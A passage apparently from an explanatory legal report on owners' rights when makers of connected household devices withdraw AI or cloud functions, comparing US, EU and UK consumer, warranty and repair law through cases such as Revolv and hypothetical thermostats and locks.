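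FULU's first major payout was for restoring functions to the early Nest thermostats that Google disconnected in October 2025. Cody Kociemba, a Nest user, wrote software that did this and published it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as NoLongerEvil-Thermostat. Another entrant, Team Dinosaur, had submitted a working solution shortly before he did, according to TechSpot's *Nonprofit paying hackers to unlock devices companies have abandoned*.

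The early Nest thermostats were more than a decade old, and a modest sum was enough to find two solutions after the official service ended. But the early Nest was well known and had many technically skilled fans. A thermostat that sold 500 units is unlikely to attract the same effort. FULU warns participants that their work can conflict with section 1201. A programmer takes less legal risk by proving to the foundation that a fix works than by publishing it, but other owners benefit only if someone publishes it.

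### What the lock and thermostat owners may do

Suppose both owners live in Minnesota and the makers have switched off the AI features. The lock's owner can still use the key and keypad. If the keypad breaks, the owner can ask for a new one, a manual and the software stored in the lock, provided that the maker supplies authorized repairers. The maker can refuse to hand over security-related material that someone could reasonably use to compromise cybersecurity, which could cover a lot of the material for a door lock. The owner cannot use repair law to restore spoken commands or face recognition.

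The thermostat's owner can ask for parts on the same terms and has more to gain from changing the software. If the maker left a local interface open, the owner can connect the thermostat to Home Assistant without breaking a digital lock, so section 1201 is not an obstacle. The owner can then pay for a model directly or do without one. If a digital lock blocks the connection, the federal exemption probably allows the owner to bypass it to restore lost functions, in both New York and Minnesota. The smart lock's owner has the same permission, but a mistake could leave the front door unsecured.

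In the EU, owners can take a broken device to any repairer, but the right-to-repair directive does not generally require the manufacturer to repair it or forbid the manufacturer from blocking the repair with software. A household can demand that the manufacturer repair its thermostat only if the thermostat is built into an electric heater. Even then, the repaired thermostat may need an AI model that nobody is obliged to run.

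## What must a device maker disclose or keep running under United States law?

Repair laws mostly don't cover servers, so an owner who has lost a remote function has to rely on general consumer law. No general federal law requires a maker to run the servers or the AI model behind a household device for a minimum time. The main federal tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and owners cannot sue under it.

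### The tests in section 5

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. Unfairness has a separate test with three parts:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

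If the maker of the $250 thermostat sold with "AI included" had budgeted for only two years of model access and did not tell buyers, the omission would probably be deceptive. If the maker meant to keep paying and later changed its mind, deception would be harder to show, and the FTC would have to argue that the shutdown was unfair. A clear end date on the box would weaken both arguments, because buyers would know how long the AI would be supported and could choose another product.

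### The Revolv hub

The FTC's best-known investigation of a device shutdown concerned Revolv, the home hub that Nest switched off in 2016. Revolv Inc. began selling the hub for $299 around September 2013. The hub controlled lights, locks, thermostats and sound systems from different brands through a phone app and a cloud service. Business Insider's *The smart-home device that Google is deliberately disabling* (2016) reported that it came with a "lifetime subscription".

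Nest bought Revolv in October 2014. It stopped selling Revolv's hub but kept the cloud service running. In late February 2016, it announced in the app and on Revolv's website that the hub and the app would stop working on May 15. According to a note on the website, the one-year warranty had expired on every hub.

Few people noticed until April 4, when Arlo Gilbert, who ran his lights and music through a Revolv hub, attacked the decision in an online post. Fortune (2016) reported that Nest responded by saying it would work with customers "on a case-by-case basis", possibly including compensation. Within a couple of weeks, Nest was offering full refunds. In *FTC's Revolv investigation*, Aaron Perzanowski (2016) guessed that the investigation was a major reason for this change. When he raised the case with FTC lawyers on the morning the story broke, they already knew about it.

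The FTC closed the investigation on July 7, 2016. Engle (2016) explained the decision on behalf of the agency's advertising division in *Nest Labs, Inc., FTC File No. 162-3119*. Her staff had been concerned that reasonable consumers would not expect the company's own actions to make their hubs unusable, and that the shutdown would cause substantial injury that owners could not reasonably avoid. The second concern matches the first two parts of the unfairness test.

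Engle's main reasons for taking no action were that Revolv had sold a limited number of hubs, Nest was refunding the full price, and Nest had told customers about the refund on the website, in the app and by email. She also relied on confidential information from Nest. Her letter expressly left open whether Nest had broken the law, so the case is a weak precedent for either side. Owners got their $299 back, but the hub still shut down, on June 19 according to Engle.

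The letter also cites the FTC's case against the pest control company Orkin, which fits some later devices better than it fits Revolv. Orkin had promised customers "lifetime" protection for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee. The FTC held in 1986 that this was unfair, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Wink advertised its hub as free of monthly fees and then introduced one. Wink could answer that Orkin broke written contracts, while its own promise was advertising. The FTC could then argue that the advertising was deceptive. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted in Business Insider, made that argument about Revolv's lifetime subscription, which Engle's letter does not mention.

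Perzanowski asked what kinds of injury the FTC would take seriously if a company did not disable the whole device. The question matters for AI features because most of today's devices would keep working without them. After the Revolv case, the FTC gave a partial answer in guidance for businesses, writing that consumers generally expect their purchases to keep working, including any support "necessary for essential functioning". A walking stick that can no longer describe obstacles would have lost an essential function, while a lock that no longer takes spoken commands but still opens with a code probably would not have. The thermostat falls between them, and much would depend on how prominently the maker had advertised the AI.

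The FTC has also lost some of its power to obtain refunds since the Revolv case. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main route to federal court to recover money for consumers. The FTC can still seek orders to stop a practice, and in some cases it can obtain money through slower routes. A maker in Nest's position today would have less reason to fear a court-ordered refund.

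### What makers tell buyers about support

In September and October 2024, FTC staff checked whether buyers could find out how long a maker would support a device, and reported the results in *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). Staff looked at 184 products in 64 categories, including door locks, thermostats and hearing aids. For each product, they spent up to three minutes each on the maker's product page and a Google search.

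Of the 184 product pages, 163 (88.6%) gave neither a support period nor an end date. Using Google, staff found no such information for 124 products. They found none by either route for 120 products, almost two-thirds of the sample. For 30 products, the search led to information that was on the maker's website, often in the help section, but missing from the product page.

Some of the published information was unreliable. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but the makers' support pages showed that one device's support was due to end in 2028 and that the other had stopped receiving security updates in 2021. In another case, Google's AI summary gave a support period of three to six months, which was actually the device's battery life.

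Staff chose products from lists of devices that PCMag and Consumer Reports had tested and from a web search for the top products of 2024, so the figures describe prominent products and may not reflect how common the problem is among all connected devices. Staff did not open manuals, warranties or terms of use linked from the product pages, and some of these may have stated a period. The three-minute limit is still a fair test of what an ordinary shopper would find.

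The study measured promises of software and app support, which do not necessarily cover an AI service. A thermostat's maker could send security updates for ten years, as promised, but stop paying for the AI model after two. A buyer who found the support date on the product page could easily think it covered the AI service too.

### What warranty law adds

FTC staff also suggested that saying nothing about updates might violate the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, the federal law on written warranties for consumer products. Under this law and the FTC's rules, a maker that offers a written warranty on a product costing more than $15 must let buyers see the warranty before the sale. The warranty must clearly describe what it covers and, where necessary for clarity, what it excludes.

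The FTC staff reason that a buyer cannot tell what a connected device's warranty covers if it doesn't say how long the software will be updated. They wrote only that this omission "may" violate the Act, depending on the facts. The argument is strongest for a warranty that promises a working "product" and does not mention the software. It is weaker for one limited to defects in materials and workmanship, like Revolv's, because ending a remote service is not a defect in either.

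The Act does not require a maker to offer a written warranty or to make one last for a particular length of time. The thermostat's maker could comply by adding a sentence that excludes the AI service.

### Federal action on subscriptions

Two months before the staff study, consumer groups asked the FTC to act on three practices. The National Law Review's *Consumer Groups Request FTC Action on Software Issues for Connected Devices* lists them as later requiring a subscription for software, making products unusable by withdrawing or neglecting their software, and preventing second-hand buyers from using the software. Janis Kestenbaum, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, read the study as a sign that the FTC was considering more enforcement. However, the study is a staff paper and creates no duties of its own.

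The FTC's separate work on subscriptions affects makers that start charging for AI features. In 2024 it adopted the "click-to-cancel" rule, which required sellers to disclose the important terms, get the customer's informed consent and make cancellation simple. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026). That left the original 1973 rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that this rule covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer declines.

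On March 11, 2026, the FTC began a new rulemaking on its Negative Option Rule by asking for public comments, which were due on April 13. After reading them, it may propose a new rule or take no further action (Covington, *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026). Meanwhile, it brings subscription cases under section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a law on online sales, and has won major settlements (Jones Day, *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, 2026).

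These rules protect owners from charges they did not agree to and from subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The thermostat's maker could not start billing the cards it has on file without the owners' consent. It could still tell owners to subscribe or lose the AI, which neither the click-to-cancel rule nor the online sales law addresses. A legal challenge to that demand would have to rely on the general tests of section 5 or on a state law.

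### State bills on support periods

Legislators in California, New York and Massachusetts proposed more specific duties in 2025 and 2026. Their bills would have required makers to announce a support period, keep to it and warn owners six months before it ended. None is known to have become law.

| | California SB 898 | New York A10132-B | Massachusetts S3190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum support period | Five years at first, then a period in line with consumers' reasonable expectations | A period not inconsistent with reasonable consumer expectations | None |
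| Shortening the period | Only for unforeseeable reasons outside the maker's control | Forbidden | Forbidden after the sale |
| Other notable duty | List lost features and security risks in the warning | List in advance, before the sale, what will stop working; stop selling a year before support ends | List lost features and security risks in the warning |
| Remedy | California's Unfair Competition Law | New York's law on deceptive practices, including the attorney general's powers | Damages for owners, including replacement costs and lost wages |
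| Last known status | Held in committee, August 13, 2026 | In the Senate Rules Committee, June 2026 | In the Senate Ways and Means Committee, July 2026 |

California's bill advanced furthest. It gained a five-year minimum support period in April 2026 and passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 8. The Civil Justice Association of California then objected that makers needed different periods for different products. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 898* (2026), the bill's author agreed to replace the five years with a standard based on the product's nature (including its "reliance on remote services"), price, and advertising, and on the support periods of similar products.

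The bill had therefore already lost its five-year minimum when the Assembly's Appropriations Committee held it on August 13. As of October, CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026) listed no later action. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

New York's *Assembly Bill A10132B* (2026) moved from the Assembly to the Senate Rules Committee and was still there on June 19. The related *Senate Bill S8507* (2025) was in the same committee. On June 4, its last session day of the year according to Lane, the Senate passed the bill on repair scores but neither of the bills on support periods.

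On July 22, a Massachusetts committee replaced the original bill, S3090, with S3190 and sent the new version to Senate Ways and Means (Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026)). On August 24, a committee considering the companion bill in the House recommended further study of the subject and a report by December 31 (Massachusetts House of Representatives' *House No. 5663* (2026)), a step that often ends a bill in Massachusetts.

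### Would "support" have included another company's AI model?

The three bills define support differently, and a maker that stopped paying for a model could have broken one while complying with another.

New York's wording is the broadest. The New York State Assembly's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026) defines support to include "service to ensure that a connected consumer product continues to fully function". It treats the cloud infrastructure related to a product's functioning as part of the product, and it has no exception for services that another company runs. If the thermostat needs a model for its advertised functions, its maker would probably have had to keep paying for that model, or a suitable replacement, throughout the announced support period. But the bill exempts medical devices, so it might not have helped the owner of the walking stick.

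The earlier S8507 covers a much narrower list of technical support, security updates and bug fixes, and Massachusetts uses almost the same list. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026) counts "necessary cloud infrastructure" as part of the product, which gives an owner some basis for arguing that the model is part of the product too. But answering the thermostat's requests is neither technical support nor an update, and the scheduled retirement of a model is not a bug. The maker would probably have had to warn owners that the AI was ending only if it ended at the same time as the announced support.

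California's bill addresses the AI vendor's role most directly. It requires makers to provide the support a consumer needs for "ordinary use", which depends on how the maker advertised the product. Printing "AI included" on the box would therefore extend this duty to the AI model. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that makers typically do not control cloud infrastructure. According to the committee's analysis, however, a maker would break the law if it stopped supporting cloud infrastructure needed for ordinary use during the announced period.

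However, a maker could shorten the period if another company's service became unavailable on "commercially reasonable terms" and the maker could not reasonably replace it. The maker would also have to show that it could not have foreseen the problem. The bill's list of such services includes APIs, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 898* (2026).

An ordinary model retirement should not meet these conditions, because a maker can foresee it and can usually switch to another model. A sudden price increase is a harder case. If Luna's price doubled, the thermostat would cost about $5.50 a year to run, which is unwelcome but hardly unreasonable for a $250 device. A maker that depended on an expensive model for continuous video could make a better argument if no cheaper model did the job.

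The six-month warning could also have been hard to give. Anthropic gives only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a maker that could not replace the model might learn of the problem four months too late to meet the deadline. The Consumer Technology Association raised the same objection about makers' plans in general. California's bill did allow for this by requiring a maker that shortened its support period to notify owners as soon as practicable.

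### What owners can claim themselves

Owners can rely on existing state warranty law without waiting for the FTC or a new state law. In most sales of consumer goods, state law adds an implied warranty of merchantability, an unwritten promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. California attaches it to every retail sale of consumer goods. The Magnuson-Moss Act forbids a maker that gives a written warranty from excluding the implied one, but the maker can often limit how long the implied warranty lasts.

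Timing is the main difficulty. The warranty concerns the condition of the goods at delivery, and a thermostat that worked well for three years seems to have been in good condition when the owner bought it. In California the implied warranty on new goods also lasts at most a year. The owner could argue that the thermostat had a hidden defect from the start, because it was designed to fail when the maker stopped paying. In *Mexia v. Rinker Boat Company* (2009), a California appeals court accepted that a hidden defect can breach the warranty even if the buyer discovers it later. But that case concerned a corroded boat, and a court may well decide that the end of a service is not a defect.

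Claims based on advertising are better suited to cases where a maker removes a function. Sony sold the PlayStation 3 game console with the ability to run another operating system, such as Linux, and removed that ability in a 2010 update. Owners could refuse the update, but then they could no longer play online. A federal court dismissed their lawsuit, and an appeals court revived part of it in 2014. Sony settled for $3.75 million and offered owners up to $65 each. They waited about eight years for the money, and the settlement did not restore the function.

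Owners often cannot bring a class action like that one, in which a few sue on behalf of all. Many companies' terms of use require each customer to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a state rule against such terms. The customers were disputing a charge of $30.22. Few people will pay a lawyer to recover that amount, or even the $250 price of a thermostat. Some contracts let customers sue in small claims court, which is probably the most practical route for one household. These contracts do not bind the FTC or a state attorney general, because neither is a party to them.

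### Liability for injuries after a remote shutdown

The walking stick's owner could be injured, which would be a much larger loss than the price of the device. *The Internet of Torts* (2019), an article by law professor Rebecca Crootof in the *Duke Law Journal*, argues that contract law and tort law (the law on compensation for injuries) together shield companies from liability for injuries they cause by remotely altering or disabling a device. The companies' contracts limit what customers can recover. Implied warranties are hard to apply because the device combines a product with a service, and a clause that warns of remote interference can defeat an injury claim. Crootof proposes changing both areas of law so that companies are liable more often for injuries they could foresee.

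Under such a rule, a maker that cut off the walking stick while its owner was crossing a road could not rely on a sentence in the terms of use. The maker would have good reason to give notice and to make the stick fail safely, for instance by announcing aloud that its vision system has stopped working. The rule would help the thermostat's owner much less, because a shutdown usually causes only inconvenience. But if a shutdown left the heating off in January and the pipes burst, the owner could claim for property damage.

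One objection is that broader liability could discourage companies from making the aids that people need most. A start-up might not sell a walking stick for blind people if every later change to its service could lead to an injury claim, or it might rent the stick out for short periods to limit the risk. A maker might also hesitate to disable a device with a dangerous security flaw, the kind of danger Vorwerk cited when it shut down Neato's servers. A duty to take reasonable care would answer much of this objection, because a maker could usually meet it by warning users and providing a safe way to stop. The duty would not help owners whose maker had run out of money. Embodied could not pay refunds when it closed, and a company in that position could not pay damages either unless it had insurance.

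## What must a seller keep running under European Union and UK law?

No general EU or UK rule requires anyone to keep an AI model available to households, but buyers have a claim if a function they paid for disappears too soon. Most disputes will therefore be about how long the function should have lasted. In the European Union, the shop that sold the device owes the buyer working goods, which can include a service that another company runs. The shop is often still in business when the maker has run out of money and cannot compensate its customers.

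### When a remote service is part of the goods

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Sale of Goods Directive, sets the basic rules for sales to consumers. Member states write it into their own law and may depart from it only where it allows them to. The shop's central duty is conformity, which means that the goods must match the contract and have the qualities a buyer can reasonably expect of that type of product. The maker's advertising and labels help determine what a buyer can expect, unless the shop could not have known about them or they could not have influenced the purchase.

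The directive has extra rules for "goods with digital elements", which are physical items that contain or connect to digital content or a digital service whose absence would "prevent the goods from performing their functions". The walking stick that describes obstacles easily qualifies. The thermostat qualifies less clearly, because it can still hold a temperature without its AI. A shop could argue that the thermostat's function is to control heating and that the AI is an extra. The owner could reply that the maker advertised interpreting remarks as one of the thermostat's functions.

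The directive's introduction gives the example of a smart television advertised with a particular video app, which makes the app part of the sale. By the same reasoning, printing "AI included" on the box makes the AI part of the sale. If there is doubt about whether a service came with the goods, the directive presumes that it did. A shop could still contest whether the thermostat needs the service to perform its functions, because the presumption does not cover that question.

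The shop is liable for a service that comes with the goods even if a third party supplies it, which covers both the maker's server and the AI vendor's model behind it. Accepting the maker's terms in an app does not release the shop from this liability. This rule suits an embedded arrangement, in which the owner cannot know which company runs which part. It does not help an owner with a direct arrangement, because the shop never sold the AI service.

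### How long the shop is liable

For an ordinary fault, the shop is liable only if the fault existed at delivery and appears within two years. Most claims about a closed server would fail because the service worked on the day of delivery. California's implied warranty has the same weakness. The directive removes the requirement that the fault exist at delivery for services that the contract provides continuously, such as traffic data for a navigation system. The shop is then also liable for faults that arise within two years of delivery, or during the whole agreed supply period if that is longer. The thermostat's AI is a continuous service because each remark needs a fresh answer from a server.

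Member states may set a longer period. Spain, for example, gives buyers of goods three years. If the shop repairs the goods, the EU's repair directive extends the liability period once, by 12 months.

The rules on proof also favor the owner of a connected device. If an ordinary fault appears within one year of delivery, the law presumes that it existed at delivery, and member states may extend this period to two years. For a continuous service, the seller has to prove throughout the liability period that the service conformed to the contract.

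The shop must also make sure the buyer is told about and receives the updates needed to keep the goods in conformity, including security updates. For a continuous service, this duty lasts as long as the liability period. For software supplied once, such as the program stored in the thermostat, it lasts as long as the buyer can reasonably expect, which may be more than two years. The shop does not have to provide new features. An owner who ignores an update after a proper warning cannot hold the shop liable for a fault that results only from not installing it.

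A shop can sell goods that fall short of normal expectations, but it must tell the buyer specifically about the shortcoming, and the buyer must accept it expressly and separately. A line such as "Features subject to change" in the shop's general terms would not meet this test. A shop has more freedom if it describes the product itself more narrowly, for example by printing "AI functions until December 2029" on a thermostat's box, so that the buyer knows what the price covers.

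When a function fails, the buyer can first demand free repair or replacement. A replacement thermostat would be useless if it depended on the same server that had been shut down, so the practical remedy is to restore the service, with the old AI model or another. If the seller refuses or cannot do this within a reasonable time, the buyer can claim a price reduction or end the contract and get a refund. The buyer cannot end the contract over a minor fault, but the seller has to prove that the fault is minor.

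The walking stick's owner could probably end the contract at once, because the stick has lost its core function. The lock's owner, whose door still opens, would more likely get a price reduction. All this assumes the owner bought the device.

### When may a trader change a digital service?

Some owners take out a separate subscription in the maker's app. That contract falls under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Digital Content Directive. The directive also covers many services that consumers receive in exchange for personal data, so it can cover a free voice assistant. It does not apply to a service that came with the goods under the sales contract.

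Article 19 of the directive regulates changes to a service that the trader provides over time. A trader may always do what is necessary to keep the service in conformity, such as fixing a security hole. Any other change has to meet these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra for it.
3. The trader explains the change clearly.
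4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the trader gives notice reasonably in advance. The notice must describe the change, its date and the right to leave, in a form the consumer can keep.

An email satisfies the last requirement, but a pop-up that vanishes from the app probably does not. The directive does not specify how many days' notice is required, which helps a maker that gets only short notice from its AI vendor.

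If the thermostat's maker moves to a successor model because the AI vendor has retired the old one, the change fits two of the valid reasons given in the directive's introduction: adaptation to "a new technical environment" and "other important operational reasons". Switching to a weaker model only to save money on tokens is harder to justify. Cost might count as an operational reason, but the contract would have to name it in advance.

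After a harmful change, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. If the maker emails customers on March 1 about a change on April 15, customers have until May 15 to leave. Someone who paid €60 for a year and leaves after four months should get €40 back. This right to end the contract does not apply if the trader lets consumers keep the old version at no extra cost, but a maker cannot offer that once the vendor has retired the model.

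Cancelling is a poor remedy for the owner of a device, because it ends a subscription of perhaps €5 a month but leaves a €250 thermostat without the service it was designed for. Article 19 also applies to changes to a service, not to the maker ending the whole contract. Whether the maker may end it by giving notice depends on the contract and on national law.

### Price clauses

The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms applies when a seller raises the price of an unchanged service. A standard term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a business raise its price without letting the customer cancel if the new price is too high.

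A price-change clause needs more than a right to cancel. In *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a case about gas contracts, the EU's Court of Justice held that consumers must be able to foresee the reasons for a price change and how the supplier will calculate it. A clause under which a maker "may adjust prices at any time" would probably fail that test. A clause that tied the fee to the AI vendor's published token price, and lowered the fee when that price fell, would have a better chance of passing.

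German courts have applied these rules to Amazon's Prime membership. In September 2022, Amazon raised the annual price in Germany by 30%, from €69 to €89.90. The consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued over the clause Amazon had relied on. In January 2025, a Düsseldorf court found that the clause was invalid and that Amazon could not raise the price unilaterally. Düsseldorf's Higher Regional Court upheld the decision on October 30, 2025, but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

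A customer who wins such a dispute keeps the old price only while the contract lasts. If the contract lets the maker end the subscription by giving notice, the maker can do so and offer a new one at the higher price.

### A thermostat bought in Germany

Suppose a household in Germany buys the thermostat from an electronics shop for €250 in December 2026. The box is labelled "AI included" and gives no end date. In month 14, the maker starts charging €5 a month for the AI. In month 30, it ends the function. The table compares this purchase with two variants, one with a stated period and one in which the household took out a separate AI subscription at €3 a month.

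| What the household bought | Month 14: the price rises to €5 a month | Month 30: the function ends |
|---|---|---|
| "AI included", no period stated | The shop must restore the AI without a fee; otherwise a price reduction or, unless the loss is minor, a refund | Probably the same claims |
| "AI included for two years" | The same claims | Normally none, unless an earlier repair extended the shop's liability |
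| Separate subscription with the maker | The old price continues unless a valid clause allows the increase or the household agrees | Return of fees paid in advance; normally no claim for the thermostat |

In month 14, the household with "AI included" should complain to the shop as well as the maker. It bought a thermostat with AI and must now pay again to use the AI, so it no longer gets what the sales contract promised. The shop does not control the maker's server, but it could solve the problem by paying the fee itself. At €5 a month, the remaining ten months of the two years would cost the shop €50.

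If the shop does nothing, the price reduction depends on what the device is worth without AI. If a similar thermostat without AI costs €150, the household could claim €100. If the loss is more than minor, the household could return the thermostat for a refund instead. German law lets the shop deduct an amount for the household's use of it. Assuming a thermostat lasts ten years, 14 months of use are worth about €29, which leaves a refund of €221.

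Month 30 is harder, because the two-year minimum has passed and nobody agreed how long the AI would last. The directive does not directly cover this case. Under section 475c of the German Civil Code, the AI must last as long as a buyer can expect, given the type and purpose of the goods and their digital elements and the circumstances of the contract. The household would argue that 30 months is far too short because people keep thermostats for ten years or more. The refund would be €187.50, after a deduction of €62.50 for use.

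The shop could reply that everyone knows AI services change quickly and that €250 cannot pay for a decade of them. This argument is more convincing if the maker uses GPT-6.2 Sol than if it uses the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. If the household loses the service as early as month 30, it seems to have the better argument. No court is known to have decided such a case.

The household that bought "AI included for two years" might still have a claim in month 30 if the shop restored the AI in month 14. If that counted as a repair, the shop's liability would run to month 36. But the rule that extends liability after a repair was written with broken parts in mind, and a court may not regard paying a fee or switching a server back on as a repair.

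The household with a subscription has the weakest position. If the price clause is invalid, it can insist on paying €3 a month, but the maker can then end the subscription by giving notice. By month 30 the household has probably lost the AI without any right to return the thermostat, because the shop did not sell the AI, unless the shop's advertising made the subscription look like part of the product.

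### Security support under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires makers of connected products to design them securely and to fix vulnerabilities during a stated support period. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the period's final month and year when they buy the product. In the FTC staff study, most American product pages gave no such date.

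Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, most of these duties start on December 11, 2027, and apply to products that reach the market from then on. The German household's thermostat reached the market too early to be covered. The regulation also exempts medical devices that fall under the EU's medical device rules, so it probably doesn't cover the walking stick.

"Support" here means security support, so it need not include the AI. The act also requires a product to protect the availability of its "essential and basic functions", even after a security incident. That rule deals with attacks and failures, so it does not cover a planned business decision to stop paying for a model, though an owner might try to use its wording against a shutdown.

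The act covers some servers because it treats a product's "remote data processing solutions" as part of the product. Processing qualifies if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the maker designed and developed the processing software or had someone do so under its responsibility. The server on which the thermostat's maker assembles prompts meets both conditions. A general model that OpenAI or Anthropic developed for thousands of customers meets the first but probably not the second, and the act's introduction excludes cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility.

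Whether the act covers a model depends on how the device's maker has organized its business. Google develops the Gemini model behind its own speakers, so the model may well count as part of the product. A rival that buys access to Gemini can argue that the model is not part of its product because it had no role in developing it. A model that a vendor adapts to the maker's instructions falls between these two cases. Even where the act covers a model, the maker has to keep it secure while it runs but may still switch it off.

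### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before member states had to apply the two 2019 directives, so it has its own rules. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods must be of satisfactory quality, fit for their purpose and as described. If an item includes digital content that doesn't meet the required standards, the item also fails to meet them, and the buyer can seek a remedy from the shop. The shop first has a chance to repair or replace the item. After that, the buyer can claim a price reduction or return the item for a refund. After the first six months, the shop may deduct an amount from the refund for use. Buyers in England and Wales generally have six years to sue.

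Section 39 of the Act fits a remote AI model well. It applies when a trader supplies digital content and the contract also gives the consumer access to a "processing facility". Through this facility, the trader "or another trader" receives digital content from the consumer and sends digital content back. A server that receives a recording from a thermostat and returns a setting closely matches this description. The facility must remain available "for a reasonable time", unless the contract gives a specific time.

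An owner in London whose thermostat lost its AI in month 30 could therefore argue that 30 months was not a reasonable time. The shop would probably answer that it sold only a thermostat, and that any access to a server came from the owner's separate agreement with the maker. It could also point to any period set in the contract. The owner's argument is promising, but no court appears to have applied section 39 to a household device. The Act's rules on unfair terms resemble the EU's and cover clauses that let a business change the price or the service without a valid reason.

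The UK's product security regime, in force since April 29, 2024, requires less of makers than the Cyber Resilience Act does. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires makers to publish a contact for security reports and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The regime does not cover AI features, and it sets no minimum length for the update period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one.

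The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains new subscription rules, which will require clear information before sign-up, reminders before renewal payments and an easy way to cancel. Consumers will also get a new cooling-off period when a free trial turns into a paid contract or a yearly contract renews. The UK government postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so a household should check that they are in force before relying on them. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

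### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU is planning its own subscription rules. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply directly in all 27 member states. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would bind any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based.

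Traders would have to remind customers before a subscription renews, let them cancel online in a few clicks and give them a way to reach a human. Under Article 20, a free trial could become a paid contract only after the customer had received a reminder and actively accepted (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*).

Some countries already have such rules. ECC-Net, the network of European consumer advice centers, notes that Germany and France require a cancel button on websites that sell subscriptions. French traders must tell customers about a renewal one to three months ahead, and Italian traders at least 30 days ahead. The problem the Commission wants to solve seems real. According to Freshfields, a law firm, 62% of consumers in the Commission's public consultation reported that subscriptions they were not using had renewed automatically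 without a reminder. People with a bad experience are more likely to answer a consultation, so the share among all consumers is probably lower.

These rules would do little to stop the tactics device makers have used. Under the proposal, Futurehome would have had to remind owners before their free trial ended and wait for them to accept, but it could still have locked the hubs of those who declined.

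The Commission's summary of the new rules covers manipulative design, influencers, personalization, addictive features, pricing and fairness in contracts. Removing functions from a device already sold is not among these subjects, or among the ten banned interface designs listed in MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business*. Since September 27, 2026, existing EU law has banned traders from hiding that a software update will impair a device, and the Commission intends to carry the current list of banned practices over into the new act. But a maker complies with that ban by announcing the damage openly, as Futurehome did.

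Article 35(6) of the proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). National authorities acting together would have a lower ceiling, of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Benton's *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (2026) instead attributes the 6% fine to a separate enforcement reform. The two accounts are compatible in practice because the Commission would investigate under that reform, a regulation it proposed at the same time.

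The European Parliament and the member states can still change the text. Even after adoption it would not apply for another 12 months.

### Stop Killing Games

Video game players made the most direct attempt to force European companies to leave a product in working order. Many games need the publisher's server even when someone plays alone, so a paid game becomes useless when the server closes. In 2024, the YouTuber Ross Scott launched the Stop Killing Games campaign, whose petition asked for a law that would make publishers leave such games playable without requiring them to run servers forever. A publisher could, for instance, release a final version that works without its server, much as Embodied's engineers did for the Moxie robot.

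The petition collected 1,294,188 verified signatures, according to TechSpot's *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures*. More than a million signatures oblige the Commission to respond but not to propose a law, and in June 2026 it declined to propose one. According to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026), the Commission refused because it considered copyright an obstacle to such a law. Techdirt, which supports the campaign, called the refusal very disappointing and argued that the public should not lose access to cultural works because a company stops supporting them.

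The copyright objection has some merit for games, since a publisher may not own all the software on its servers and may be unable to hand it over. It would be stronger for a thermostat's AI, because the maker has no copy of the vendor's model. But a law could still require the maker to leave owners with a thermostat that follows a stored schedule and accepts commands from other software in the home, since the maker needs only its own program to provide those functions.

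The organizers replied that the decision had surprised nobody and that "the fight goes on". Scott said that the Commission "is no longer the deciding factor" (Bailey, 2026, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*). The campaign now wants members of the European Parliament to amend legislation already under way, mainly the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission had not yet published the act when the campaign announced this plan in June. Parliament can now propose amendments, but one that covered only video games would give the owners of locks and thermostats no new protection.

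## Which industries must keep serving households, and how does the duty work?

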